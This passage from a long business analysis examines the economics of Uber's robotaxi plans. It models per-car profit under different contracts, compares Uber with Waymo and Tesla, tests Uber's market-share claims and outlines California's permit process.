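| Card fees and customer support | $1 a trip (assumed) | $5,500 | $9,100 | $11,000 |
| **Profit or loss** | | **−$4,000** | **$24,300** | **$38,500** |

The figures are rounded, so the columns don't add up exactly. They leave out interest, promotions, taxes and Uber's own engineers and managers. Interest alone could cost $6,000 in the first year if the full $75,000 were borrowed at 8 percent.

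About $46,400 of the car's yearly cost is fixed. Each trip leaves $7.75 after its own costs, so the car needs between 16 and 17 trips a day to break even. Each daily trip beyond that adds about $2,800 a year in profit. This is why Uber talks so much about trips per vehicle per day, and why the evidence from Austin and Atlanta matters to its investors.

The fare matters just as much. According to Uber's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026), robotaxi rides in Los Angeles cost about 20 percent less than an equivalent UberX, its standard ride, while those in San Francisco cost at least 15 percent more. At a fare of $12, the car making 25 trips a day loses $3,000 a year. At $17.25, it makes nearly $45,000. A developer could therefore make a good profit in San Francisco and lose money in Los Angeles with the same car and number of trips. Its Los Angeles cars would probably also make fewer trips.

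The five-year life may be optimistic. At 25 trips a day the car covers 73,000 miles a year, or 365,000 over five years. If it lasts only three years, its yearly cost rises to $25,000 and the profit falls to $14,300.

Uber also has to compare the robotaxi with the human drivers it would replace. Uber reported that its rides business earned an operating profit of 7.6 percent of gross bookings in the second quarter of 2026. That is $10,400 on $136,900 of fares, and Uber doesn't have to buy a car. The robotaxi in the table becomes more profitable for Uber than human drivers at about 19 trips a day. The real threshold is higher because the 7.6 percent already accounts for many overheads that the table leaves out.

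### What each contract would earn

The next table applies the three contracts to the same car. Under the fixed payment, Uber pays the developer $280 a day. Under the commission contract, Uber keeps 20 percent of each fare. In both cases the developer owns the car and pays to run it, while Uber pays for card fees and customer support. When Uber owns the car, it pays all the costs and the developer gets only the license fee. The daily payment and the commission rate are also assumptions. The developer must still cover the cost of creating its software from the amounts shown.

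| Contract | Who earns it | 15 trips a day | 25 trips a day | 30 trips a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed daily payment | Uber | −$25,600 | $25,600 | $51,100 |
| | Developer | $34,700 | $20,700 | $13,700 |
| Commission | Uber | $11,000 | $18,300 | $21,900 |
| | Developer | −$1,800 | $28,000 | $42,900 |
| Uber owns the car | Uber | −$4,000 | $24,300 | $38,500 |
| | Developer | $13,100 | $21,900 | $26,300 |

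The fixed daily payment is Uber's biggest gamble. It also gives the developer little reason to keep the cars busy, because a busier car costs more to charge, repair and insure but doesn't earn the developer more. Paying per trip would avoid this problem.

Owning a robotaxi earns Uber more than taking a 20 percent commission only if the car makes more than about 22 trips a day. At 25 trips, the difference is $6,100 a year on a $75,000 purchase, a return of about 8 percent before interest. That is a small return for the risk of hours without passengers and falling vehicle values. On these numbers, Uber's main reason to buy robotaxis is to secure a supply of them.

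But Uber can't choose its commission freely. If a strong developer will pay only 10 percent, Uber's yearly earnings from the car drop from $18,300 to $4,600, because card fees and support still cost the same.

### How much of Uber's business 120,000 robotaxis would be

At 25 trips a day each, 120,000 robotaxis would complete 3 million trips a day, or 21 million a week. Uber reported about 300 million trips a week in August, so the robotaxis would account for about 7 percent. The share would be about 4 percent at 15 trips a day and more than 8 percent at 30.

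The 300 million includes deliveries. If three-quarters of Uber's trips were rides, which is only a guess, the robotaxis' share of rides would be about 9 percent. But Uber will probably have grown a lot by the time all the vehicles arrive. Its trips in the third quarter of 2026 were 16 percent higher than a year before, according to secwatch.observer. That increase, about 43 million trips a week, is twice what the whole promised fleet would carry.

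The current fleet is tiny by comparison. At 25 trips a day each, the 700 AVs that Uber expected to have by the end of 2026 would make 122,500 trips a week, or 0.04 percent of Uber's total. That is hard to reconcile with Khosrowshahi's statement in August that AVs were doing "hundreds of thousands" of trips a week, since even 200,000 would require more than 1,100 robotaxis at that rate. He may have meant the whole industry, or he may have included supervised vehicles and delivery robots.

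The promised fleet could affect Uber's profit more than its number of trips. If Uber took the 20 percent commission in the table on all 120,000 vehicles, it would get about $2.2 billion a year. If it owned them all, it would make $2.9 billion a year at 25 trips per vehicle per day, but lose nearly $500 million at 15. Any of these results would be noticeable next to Uber's operating income, which was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

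Some of the gain would come at the expense of Uber's existing business. If every robotaxi trip replaced one with a human driver, Uber would lose about $1.2 billion of the profit it now makes on those trips. The loss would be smaller if robotaxis also brought in new customers, but it is unproven that they would.

### Is Uber giving up its asset-light business?

Analysts have pressed Uber about vehicle ownership for more than a year. In November 2025 Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked who would own the 100,000 vehicles Uber had talked about deploying. Khosrowshahi replied on Uber's call that the company could use its own balance sheet early on to prove the fleets made money, and that outside investors would eventually own them. He compared these investors to REITs, companies that own buildings such as hotels and pay most of their income to shareholders. In February he made the point again, citing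 Marriott, which doesn't have to own the hotels that carry its name.

Uber has said in writing that it intends to remain asset-light in the long term, but may buy some vehicles directly in the first years to "shape the category" and launch sooner. Khosrowshahi said in February that banks and other investors already lent to some fleet operators that buy electric cars for Uber's human drivers, and that he expected them to finance autonomous vehicles the same way.

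The hotel comparison has two weaknesses. A robotaxi may last five years, while a hotel can last for decades, so the robotaxi's owner needs to earn the money back quickly. The owner also has little choice about whom to work with, because the car runs on one developer's software, whereas a hotel owner who falls out with Marriott can switch to another brand.

An investor might not earn enough at first. Suppose an investor buys the car in the table and pays Uber a 20 percent commission and the developer 30 cents a mile. At 25 trips a day, the investor makes $6,100 a year before interest, or 8 percent of the purchase price. At 30 trips the return is 22 percent, while at 15 trips the investor loses $14,900 a year. Few lenders would accept that range of returns without the kind of guarantee from Uber described earlier.

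Uber's share investments also continued to distort its reported profits. They gained $1.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, then lost $476 million before tax in the third, when Uber's net income was only $512 million. Some of Uber's stakes are in companies unrelated to AVs, but buying more shares in young AV developers will add to these swings.

Szumski, who prefers asset-light partnerships, kept his estimate of Uber's value at $76 a share in November and rated its uncertainty as very high. He was optimistic about food delivery, but less sure how quickly Uber would adopt AVs, what form its deals would take and how much money they would make.

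### Will developers or Uber keep the profit?

Uber's supporters think it can make good profits without making the best robotaxi. Singh (2026), in *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*, says Khosrowshahi wants developers to compete over the car while Uber controls the passenger relationship, booking, dispatch and payment. By November, Uber had more than 30 autonomous-vehicle partners. Each of them needs customers, and building a popular app from scratch is expensive.

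Having several suppliers, as Uber plans to in London, should also help it bargain. Cutting the software fee by only five cents a mile would save $3,650 a year for each car in the table.

Buying the cars makes this harder, though. Once Uber owns thousands of Lucids fitted with Nuro's software, it can't quickly switch them to another developer's system. Nuro will then have more bargaining power when the license comes up for renewal than it had before Uber ordered the cars, unless the contract already fixes the fee for the life of the cars.

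Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley raised the critics' argument with Khosrowshahi in February. He said that a few companies have often come to dominate technologies that need heavy investment, and that the same might happen with AVs because safety is so important. If only one or two developers can run a safe robotaxi in most cities, they can demand a larger share of the fare or sell rides through their own apps. Waymo already has the vehicles and customers to do this.

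Khosrowshahi answered that carmaking has always had many companies, partly because countries like to support their own. He expects that within ten years every new car will have software that can drive it at least some of the time, so Uber will have many suppliers to choose from. He also pointed out that Uber was "the winner who has taken most" in ride-hailing. Yet in remarks published the same day, Uber argued that transportation was too important to be "winner-take-all" or even "winner-take-most". Uber expects a few apps to sell most rides while many companies compete to supply them, which would be the best combination for its business.

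Uber could still have problems if his forecast comes true. If self-driving cars become easy to buy, a fleet operator or a rival such as Lyft can buy them too. Uber would then have to rely on customer loyalty and its ability to keep cars busy, and competitors with the same cars could push fares down.

Uber expects several AV developers to succeed, and it compares them to the companies behind AI models. In its August remarks, Uber noted that apps increasingly choose the right AI model for each task, and that the model companies sell both directly and through other businesses. It expects AV developers to do the same. The comparison is reasonable, but it implies an awkward position for Uber, because an app built on someone else's AI model may compete with its supplier for the same customers.

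Khosrowshahi gave another version of the argument in August, when Nikhil Devnani of Bernstein asked about cities where robotaxis compete with Uber. He said that Google had come late to AI search but had won anyway because of its brand and reach, and that people were using Google more than they had a year earlier. He expected Uber to do equally well. But Google succeeded partly with AI models it developed itself. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, so it would have to do the same with other companies' technology.

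### How much profit is at risk

Uber's other main reply is that robotaxis threaten less of its business than investors think. Its 20 largest American cities bring in only 25 percent of its US profit. Khosrowshahi said on Uber's February call that 60 percent of gross bookings from rides come from outside the United States. The 20 cities provide 30 percent of US bookings, so they account for roughly 12 percent of what customers spend on Uber rides worldwide.

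The 25 percent figure is less reassuring because it covers only trips within official city limits, as the US Census Bureau defines them, according to a footnote in Uber's remarks. Robotaxi companies choose their own boundaries, and Waymo's Phoenix service, for example, covers several cities. Airports provide 15 percent of Uber's gross bookings from rides, and some lie outside the limits of the cities they serve. A company that offered robotaxis across the 20 metropolitan areas would therefore compete for more than a quarter of Uber's US profit, though Uber hasn't said how much more.

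Uber has room to grow in its less dense markets. Krishnamurthy told analysts in August that fewer than 10 percent of eligible people in those American markets had used Uber in the previous year, compared with more than half in dense ones. Uber's margins are also higher in the less dense markets. Growth there would protect Uber if it lost business in city centers. But it does less to justify spending $10 billion on robotaxis, because Uber expects human drivers to provide most rides there for years.

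Khosrowshahi has been fairly open about robotaxis earning less at first. In February he told Justin Post of Bank of America that Uber always launches new products at lower margins than its established ones and improves those margins later. He also said the contracts Uber was signing would be profitable at current fares once the fleets were large enough.

The "current fares" condition matters because fares may fall. On the same call, Krishnamurthy said that once robotaxis covered the base load, cheaper vehicles would let Uber lower its prices and find more customers. Robotaxis would provide most of the rides in some cities only much later. But cheaper vehicles may not be enough to pay for lower prices. In the accounts above, a 20 percent fare cut costs $27,400 a year, while the car costs $15,000. Even a free car wouldn't cover the fare cut, so Uber would also need cheaper software, insurance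 and remote help, or many more trips.

### Uber Autonomous Solutions

Uber can also earn money from robotaxis by selling developers the services they need to run them, which it does under the name Uber Autonomous Solutions. In February Uber said it was working on fleet management, charging, financing, data collection, remote assistance and insurance.

For the car making 25 trips a day, charging, repairs, insurance, cleaning, depot space and remote help cost a developer about $66,500 a year, nearly half of the car's fares. If Uber supplied all of these services and kept 10 percent as profit, it would make about $6,650 per vehicle a year. It could also sell them to a developer that takes bookings through its own app, so it might still earn something from a partner that stopped selling rides on Uber.

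Uber should be better at some fleet tasks than others. It already works with fleet operators in many cities, and Khosrowshahi argued in February that this would keep its running costs down. Charging and cleaning are much the same for every electric car, so one depot could serve several developers. Remote assistance is harder to share because the assistants have to use each developer's tools and understand how its software behaves.

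Uber can offer driving data as a service to many developers at once. In August Uber said that AV Labs was deploying hundreds of cars with sensors that can record millions of miles a month. Uber and Nvidia also plan to collect more than 3 million hours of driving data for their partners. Uber pays to record a street once and can then supply the recording to all the developers. It hasn't said what it charges for the data.

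Insurance could be valuable, since Uber has long experience of insuring rides. But if Uber insures a partner's robotaxis, it takes back the accident risk that a commission contract leaves with the partner. A software fault, unlike a human driver's mistake, could cause similar crashes in many cars at once, and Uber can't estimate how likely that is from its records of human drivers.

Uber gave no revenue figure for these services in its August remarks, and they will earn little until its fleet is much larger. At the same 10 percent margin, the services would earn about $13 million a year with the 2,000 vehicles Uber expects in 2027, compared with $800 million with all 120,000.

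## Uber against Waymo and Tesla in 2026

Uber expects most robotaxi developers to want access to its customers, but Waymo and Tesla can find their own. Waymo develops its driving system, installs it in cars from other manufacturers and sells most of its rides through its own app. Tesla builds the car, the software and the app. Uber sells rides in other companies' vehicles, or in vehicles it buys and operates with other companies' software.

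Waymo keeps the whole fare in most of its cities, but it pays for research, cars, depots and marketing. Tesla has the same costs, except that it makes its own cars and hopes to add more that belong to its customers. Uber's approach needs the least money, and Uber can replace a supplier that fails. But it can't offer robotaxis in a city until a partner is ready, and a successful partner may decide it no longer needs Uber.

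### How the three services compare

Waymo had at least 3,800 robotaxis on 1 September 2026, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), which drew on figures from Bloomberg. More than 1,200 were in the San Francisco Bay Area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. That week Waymo opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where tens of thousands of people had signed up. This brought it to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

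More than 500 of Waymo's cars carry Uber's customers, over 300 of them in Austin and over 200 in Atlanta. The table counts these cars for both companies. A dash marks a missing figure.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in service | At least 3,800 (September 2026) | – | Over 500 Waymo cars (September 2026); about 700 fully driverless vehicles expected by year-end (November 2026) |
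| Fully driverless | All public service (September 2026) | Some rides in Austin (January 2026) | All Waymo cars (September 2026); some other vehicles carry safety operators (August 2026) |
| Cities | 14, two of them through Uber (September 2026) | Include Austin (June 2025) and Houston (October 2026) | 7 (August 2026) |
| Paid rides per week | More than 500,000 (July 2026) | – | About 95,000 in Waymo cars (estimate, September 2026) |
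| Vehicle cost | New Ojai cheaper than the Jaguar (August 2026) | Under $30,000 planned for the Cybercab (October 2024) | $70,000 to $80,000 for the Lucid (August 2026) |
| Stated targets | Ojai in three more cities in 2026 (August 2026); own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028 (July 2026) | Cybercab production before 2027 (October 2024) | As many as 15 cities by the end of 2026 (August 2026); over 2,000 vehicles by 2027 (November 2026) |

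The estimate of Uber's weekly rides assumes 27 trips per car per day, within the range Khosrowshahi gave in August. The figure for Waymo comes from The Next Web's *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (2026) and is equivalent to about 2.2 million rides a month.

Herger's own estimate of 4 million rides a month is probably much too high. He scaled it up from 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area, but Waymo completed only about 1.3 million a month in all of California in July and August, according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

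The same data provide a new way to check Uber's claim that it keeps robotaxis busier. In September Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California. With 2,100 or more cars in the Bay Area and Los Angeles, that is at most 24 trips per car per day, up from at most 20 in July and August. Uber's 27 trips would be at least 35 percent more than Waymo's figure for July and August, but could be only about 10 percent more than its figure for September.

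### From a lawsuit to a partnership

Waymo and Uber agreed in 2024 to work together in Austin and Atlanta. CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis coming to Austin and Atlanta next year via Uber app* called them "once-bitter rivals"; they had settled a lawsuit over trade secrets six years earlier. The companies announced that customers would find the cars "only on the Uber app" and that the fleet would grow to hundreds over time. It did, but the partnership didn't spread to any more cities.

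After the Atlanta launch in June 2025, Waymo opened in six new cities through its own app, according to *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*, a Bloomberg story on TTNews. Uber and Waymo then ended their Phoenix partnership, in May 2026 according to Smart Cities Dive, which cites the Financial Times, or in June according to The Next Web.

Uber forecasts that developers will sell rides through both their own apps and Uber's. The best test of that forecast was in Phoenix, where customers could book a Waymo through either company's app, but the arrangement lasted less than three years.

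On 24 July 2026 Uber confirmed that Waymo had given notice that it planned to open its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. An Uber spokesperson said the current fleet would stay on Uber's app until at least May 2028, when the contract ends. Customers in both cities should therefore be able to book a Waymo through either company for at least four months. The Financial Times had reported that Waymo was exploring ways to leave the partnership altogether.

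The exclusivity also restricted Uber. Its spokesperson said Waymo's move would allow Uber to launch with other AV developers in Austin and Atlanta, and that Uber would be ready to do so. Until then, Uber can't compare Waymo with a competitor in its best-known robotaxi markets, as it plans to do with Wayve and Baidu in London.

Uber's shares closed below $66 that day, their lowest in more than a year. On Uber's earnings call twelve days later, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked about the company's relationship with Waymo. Khosrowshahi called Waymo "a very, very important partner" and said he believed the two would still be operating in Austin and Atlanta in 2027. This offered little reassurance, because the contract already covered all of 2027. Investors were more concerned about what would happen after May 2028.

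### Why the partners fell out

Bloomberg reported, according to The Next Web, that Uber had become frustrated with Waymo over safety problems, slow disclosure of incidents and what Uber considered unsustainable economics. Uber dispatched the cars and Waymo drove them, and the companies disagreed about who was responsible when something went wrong. When dozens of empty Waymo cars circled a cul-de-sac in Atlanta in May, Waymo blamed Uber's routing.

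The fee Waymo pays Uber probably isn't large enough to explain the split. If Uber keeps 20 percent of a $15 fare, as assumed earlier, it would collect about $14 million a year from 500 cars making 25 trips a day each. According to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026), the division of Alphabet that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $22 million a day.

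Waymo has more to gain from dealing with customers directly. A customer who likes Waymo's cars in San Francisco can't reliably order one on a trip to Austin, because Uber might send a human driver. With its own app in both cities, Waymo could promise every customer a Waymo, set its own prices and learn where they want to go. It could also expand without negotiating with Uber about each new area.

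### What Uber would lose in Austin and Atlanta

Losing Waymo would barely affect Uber's profit. On the same assumptions, Uber earns about $9 million a year from the 500 cars after card fees and customer support. Its operating income was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

But Uber would lose most of its driverless fleet. If it has 700 fully driverless vehicles at the end of 2026, the 500 Waymos will be about 70 percent of them. If Uber meets its target of more than 2,000 vehicles by 2027, those 500 would be at most a quarter of the total, and their departure in 2028 would be much easier to absorb. If its other partners are late, Uber could reach May 2028 with few vehicles to replace the Waymos.

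Uber would find it harder to replace customers than cars. If the estimate that Waymo provides about a fifth of Uber's rides in Austin is right, many Uber customers there have already ridden in a Waymo. Suppose one of them takes ten Uber trips a month, including two in a Waymo. After installing Waymo's app, the customer might use it for five trips inside Waymo's service area, and Uber would lose three human-driven trips as well as the two in a Waymo. Waymo's service area in Austin grew from 37 square miles at launch to 150 by September 2026, so it now covers many more of the trips that Uber's customers take.

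Uber would keep some advantages in the two cities. It already manages the depots, and other developers' electric cars need the same charging and cleaning. Human drivers would still serve trips outside Waymo's area. Uber has until January 2028 to prepare a competing robotaxi, although it can't build a local record with one before then.

The Next Web noted that none of Uber's other partners operated near Waymo's scale in July, and that several wouldn't have vehicles on the road until late 2026 or later. Rivian, for example, doesn't expect to start until 2028. Nuro's driverless Lucids are the more likely replacement, but Uber's first markets for them are the Bay Area, Houston and, according to Smart Cities Dive, Los Angeles.

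### Waymo's growth, and its empty cars

*Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in August Waymo had about 300 Ojais, a cheaper vehicle that uses Waymo's sixth-generation driving system. Customers in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco could get either an Ojai or an older Jaguar, and Waymo planned to bring the Ojai to Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego later in the year. Ojais made up only about 8 percent of the fleet in August, so Waymo had yet to see most of the savings.

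Waymo was also expanding its service area. In late October it announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles in one week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The areas in Herger's table add up to about 1,600 square miles, so the expansion, which did not include Austin or Atlanta, was an increase of roughly 16 percent.

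Waymo is also preparing for Europe. In August it announced plans to launch in Germany, starting with mapping and tests with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Sixty percent of spending on Uber rides happens outside the United States, and Uber had just named Germany among its standout markets. Waymo is a long way from carrying passengers there, but Uber can't assume that Waymo will stay out of its foreign markets.

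Waymo's ridership in California was weaker than this expansion suggests. It provided a record 1.53 million rides there in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier, but Hubbard calculates that the weekly rate was only about 8 percent above the previous peak in April. Rides fell 3 percent from the second quarter to the third. Waymo had suspended freeway trips for more than two months, until the end of July, which probably explains part of the drop.

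Meanwhile, the cars drove 18 percent more miles than in the second quarter. They had no passenger for 47.9 percent of those miles, up from 41.1 percent. Total miles driven per ride rose from about 6.7 to 8.2.

The extra 1.5 miles add only about 30 cents to the cost of each ride, at the 20 cents a mile assumed earlier for charging and repairs. The bigger problem is that a car earns nothing while it drives empty, and its owner has still paid for it. More empty driving also meant more work for Waymo's remote team, which helped cars about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters.

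These numbers fit Uber's longstanding argument that a robotaxi company without human drivers will struggle to keep a growing fleet busy, but they don't prove it. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, sent cars to prepare new areas, or positioned them poorly while freeway service returned. The second explanation is plausible because California had approved an expansion into Sacramento, San Diego and more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles in August. Uber also hasn't published the share of empty miles in Austin and Atlanta, where it dispatches Waymo's cars.

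Waymo can afford to run cars empty for longer than most companies. Its investors valued it at $126 billion, and Alphabet has accepted large losses in the division that includes it. At its third-quarter rate, the division would lose $10 billion in about 15 months, while Uber expects to commit that amount over several years. Some of the loss comes from the division's other businesses. Waymo's rides probably brought in only about a third of the division's $372 million in quarterly revenue, since 500,000 rides a week at $20 each would come to $130 million a quarter.

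### Tesla's cheaper car

Tesla is trying to make robotaxis much cheaper than Waymo's. It relies on cameras and a neural network trained to judge distance and speed from video, while Waymo also uses radar and lidar. Lidar measures distance directly and works in the dark. A camera-based system has to estimate distance from clues such as an object's apparent size and how its position changes as the car moves.

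Cameras cost little, and Tesla can collect training video from its customers' cars. But low sun, fog or dirt can impair several cameras at once, and Tesla has no second kind of sensor to check them against. Most of Uber's partners have chosen to combine cameras with other kinds of sensors. Rivian's R2, for example, will also have radar and lidar.

In October 2024 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, presented the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. He expected it to cost less than $30,000 and to enter production before 2027. Tesla built the first production Cybercab in Texas in February 2026.

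If Tesla meets that price, it could undercut Uber. In the earlier yearly accounts for one robotaxi, a $75,000 car costs $15,000 a year. At the same rate, a $30,000 car would cost $6,000, saving about $1 a trip at 25 trips a day. Tesla also wouldn't have to pay another company for software, which would save the assumed license fee Uber pays of 30 cents a mile, or $2.40 a trip. Together these savings are more than a fifth of a $15 fare, though Tesla has to recover its development costs, and a Cybercab can't carry a family of four.

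Tesla has repeatedly missed its own forecasts for launching a robotaxi service. In April 2019, Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla opened a limited service in Austin in June 2025, days before Waymo's launch in Atlanta (Liedtka, 2025, *Uber and Waymo are rolling out robotaxi services in Atlanta*). Musk had promised more than five years earlier that Tesla would quickly overtake Waymo (AP News, 2025, *Waymo's robotaxis to start carrying passengers in Atlanta, expanding Uber partnership*).

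Tesla's robotaxis in Austin started with an employee in the front passenger seat. In the Bay Area, Tesla launched its service in 2025 with employees in the driver's seat because it lacked the permits for a driverless service. In July 2025, Musk said Tesla's service could reach half of the American population by the end of the year, but it fell far short. In January 2026, Tesla began giving some rides in Austin with no employee in the car.

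By late October 2026 Tesla's operating area in Houston covered about 250 square miles, according to Lambert. Waymo's covered 50 in September. A larger area lets customers take more kinds of trips, but it is a poor guide to how long they will wait for a car. Waymo had at least 50 cars in Houston, or at least one per square mile, and Tesla would need about 250 to match that minimum density. Lambert contrasted Tesla's Houston area with Waymo's expansion in cities where its cars have nobody in the driver's seat.

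Tesla is a smaller competitor to Uber than Waymo is today, but it could push fares down more later. Waymo has shown that it can run thousands of driverless cars, at a high cost. Tesla has the factories to build cheap cars in very large numbers, but it hasn't shown that they can drive themselves across whole cities as reliably as Waymo's do. Tesla has its own app and hasn't offered its cars to Uber. Uber could still sell rides in camera-only cars from another developer, so it doesn't need to choose between Tesla's approach and Waymo's.

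### Uber's alternatives to Waymo

Zoox is one of the few American developers besides Waymo whose robotaxis already carry the public. Khosrowshahi expected to add them to Uber's network in Las Vegas by the end of 2026. But Zoox has its own app and Amazon's money, so Uber could help it become known in a city and then have to compete with it, as happened with Waymo.

Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide also have experience running driverless services, and Uber can use them in Europe and the Middle East. They are unlikely to replace Waymo in Austin because US rules restrict Chinese software in connected cars. Uber therefore has more bargaining power with developers abroad than in the United States, where it most needs another supplier.

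Lyft also limits Uber's bargaining power. A developer that dislikes Uber's terms can offer its cars to Lyft, as Waymo has done. But The Next Web reported that Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, has called Lyft's deal with Waymo a "situationship", acknowledging that Waymo is in the stronger position. Waymo controls the cars and the software, and more and more of its customers book directly. If Uber and Lyft bid against each other for the few proven robotaxis, the developer will get better terms. This gives Uber another reason to buy Lucids, which Nuro can't withdraw.

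### Is Uber losing customers to Waymo?

In August Uber told investors that its "category share" in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix was higher than a year earlier, both across each city and inside the areas where AVs operate. If so, Uber has gained share in the three cities where Waymo has the most cars, which would be the best evidence yet that it can compete with robotaxis outside its network.

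However, Uber gave no percentages and didn't define the category. It may have measured trips or spending, and it didn't say whether it counted Waymo's rides, although the mention of AV areas suggests it did.

These choices matter because a company and its faster-growing competitor can both gain share in a growing market. In the hypothetical city below, Uber's rides grow by 20 percent and Waymo's by 50 percent, which is about Waymo's growth rate in California in the year to September 2026.

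| | First year | Second year, Lyft unchanged | Second year, Lyft up 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's rides | 60 | 72 | 72 |
| Lyft's rides | 25 | 25 | 27.5 |
| Waymo's rides | 15 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| All rides | 100 | 119.5 | 122 |
| Uber's share | 60.0% | 60.3% | 59.0% |
| Waymo's share | 15.0% | 18.8% | 18.4% |
| Uber's share if Waymo is left out | 70.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |

Uber's share rises slightly if Lyft stays flat and falls if Lyft grows by 10 percent, even though Uber sells the same number of rides. Waymo gains share in both cases. Uber's claim could therefore be accurate mainly because Lyft is losing customers to both competitors. If Waymo were left out of the category, Uber's share would rise in both cases.

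Prices also affect the result. Uber said that Los Angeles and San Francisco were among the American markets where its prices fell the most, and that trips there grew much faster than in the rest of the country. Krishnamurthy said Uber was using its insurance savings to lower fares, particularly in California. If all rides in the example cost the same in the first year, and Uber then cuts its prices by 10 percent while Lyft keeps its prices the same, Uber's share of rides still rises to 60.3 percent, but its share of spending falls to 57.7 percent.

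Cutting fares is an ordinary way to compete, and Uber may be able to keep doing it because it expects a change in California's insurance law to bring further savings from 2027. But market share gained through lower fares reflects Uber's prices more than any customer preference for its mix of robotaxis and human drivers, especially as Uber offered no robotaxis in San Francisco or Los Angeles.

The timing of the comparison also favored Uber. Uber made its remarks in August, when it reported second-quarter results, and Waymo's weekly rides in California had fallen in May and June while its cars were off the freeways. By September, Waymo was giving 13 percent more rides a week than in June. But Hubbard notes that protests in Los Angeles had reduced Waymo's ridership in the summer of 2025, which would have made it easier for Waymo to show growth a year later.

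Phoenix might be the more convincing case. Uber could count Waymo rides booked through its app there in 2025, but it lost those rides when the partnership ended. If its share still rose, other rides must have more than replaced them. But Uber didn't say how many Waymo rides it had been selling in Phoenix, so the loss may have been very small.

Independent evidence is limited. A consumer survey in William Blair's *The Mobility Stack* (2026) found that Uber kept its lead in ride-hailing as the market consolidated, and that adoption was strong but might be growing more slowly. This supports the view that Uber is healthy overall, but Uber could lead in a broad survey and still be losing business in a few city centers. Card-spending data for each operating area that included Waymo and separated Uber from Lyft would test Uber's claim much better.

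### One app or several?

Uber expects many developers to produce good robotaxis, and it expects most of them to sell rides both directly and through Uber. The second prediction has been less accurate so far. Waymo tried selling rides through both its own app and Uber's in Phoenix, then stopped. It will try again in Austin and Atlanta in 2028, but possibly only until its contract with Uber ends.

Uber compares robotaxis to hotels, which use travel sites mainly to fill rooms that would otherwise stay empty. Waymo had little reason to use Uber this way while it was short of cars, but nearly half of its miles in California are now empty, and it keeps adding vehicles. If it can't find enough customers for them, selling rides through Uber during quiet hours could become attractive again. Waymo could also lower its own fares, which would fill the cars without giving Uber anything.

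Khosrowshahi argues that Uber has time to develop other partners. He told analysts in August that AVs accounted for less than 0.5 percent of Uber's trip volume, whereas by some estimates AI had already taken 20 percent of internet search. He expects physical machines to spread more slowly because cities have to approve them. That is reasonable for Uber as a whole, but individual cities can change faster. In Austin, Waymo's share of public rides on Uber rose from zero to around a fifth in roughly a year.

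Investors have been less patient. Bloomberg reported in July that Uber's shares had fallen after almost every Waymo announcement that didn't include Uber. Szumski still credits Uber with a "narrow" economic moat, which means Morningstar expects Uber's competitive advantage to protect its profits for at least ten years. Khosrowshahi thinks it will take ten years for every new car to be able to drive itself at least some of the time, which would give Uber plenty of suppliers, but Waymo will be selling its own rides in Austin and Atlanta long before then.

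## Permits, safety incidents and drivers' work

Uber will need other developers' robotaxis to replace Waymo's in Austin and Atlanta, and those developers need permission before they can sell rides. In California, two state agencies decide whether to grant it, and cities have no veto. In London, a national agency issues the permit for driverless rides, but only if the city's transport authority agrees. New York City has allowed testing, but there is no complete process for approving a commercial service there.

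### California's two regulators

A robotaxi developer in California first applies to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues separate permits for testing with a safety operator, testing without one, and deployment. To carry passengers, the developer also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

The CPUC runs pilot and deployment programs, each with one version for supervised cars and another for driverless ones. Companies can't charge for pilot rides, as CPUC (2026) explained in a letter approving a request from Waymo. To sell driverless rides, a company needs deployment permits from both agencies. CPUC staff review the application, and the commissioners then consider a resolution, according to CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal one commissioner published in September.

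Nuro, whose software drives Uber's Lucids, shows how long getting permits can take. In May 2026 it had the DMV's permit for driverless testing but still needed a DMV deployment permit and a driverless ride-hailing permit from the CPUC. Electrek (2026) reported that it had applied for neither. Nuro later received the CPUC's pilot permit for cars with a safety operator, and said it was one of five companies with both that permit and the driverless testing permit.

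The driverless tests that began in November cover Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, according to Focal News' *Uber Launches Driverless Robotaxi Testing in Bay Area* (2026). The service is planned to open to the public in early 2027. If Nuro has only a driverless pilot permit when it opens, Uber will be able to carry passengers but not charge them.

The California DMV tightened its rules in April 2026. A developer now has to drive an ordinary-sized AV 50,000 miles with a safety operator before it can get a driverless testing or deployment permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The rule will hardly delay a developer with Nuro's test fleet, since 100 cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in five days.

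California's cities have much less influence. In January 2023 San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's plan to operate commercially throughout the city, citing emergency calls about stopped cars and erratic driving. The CPUC approved it that August. San Francisco sued, and a state appeals court upheld Waymo's permit in 2025, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

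### London's licensed driver

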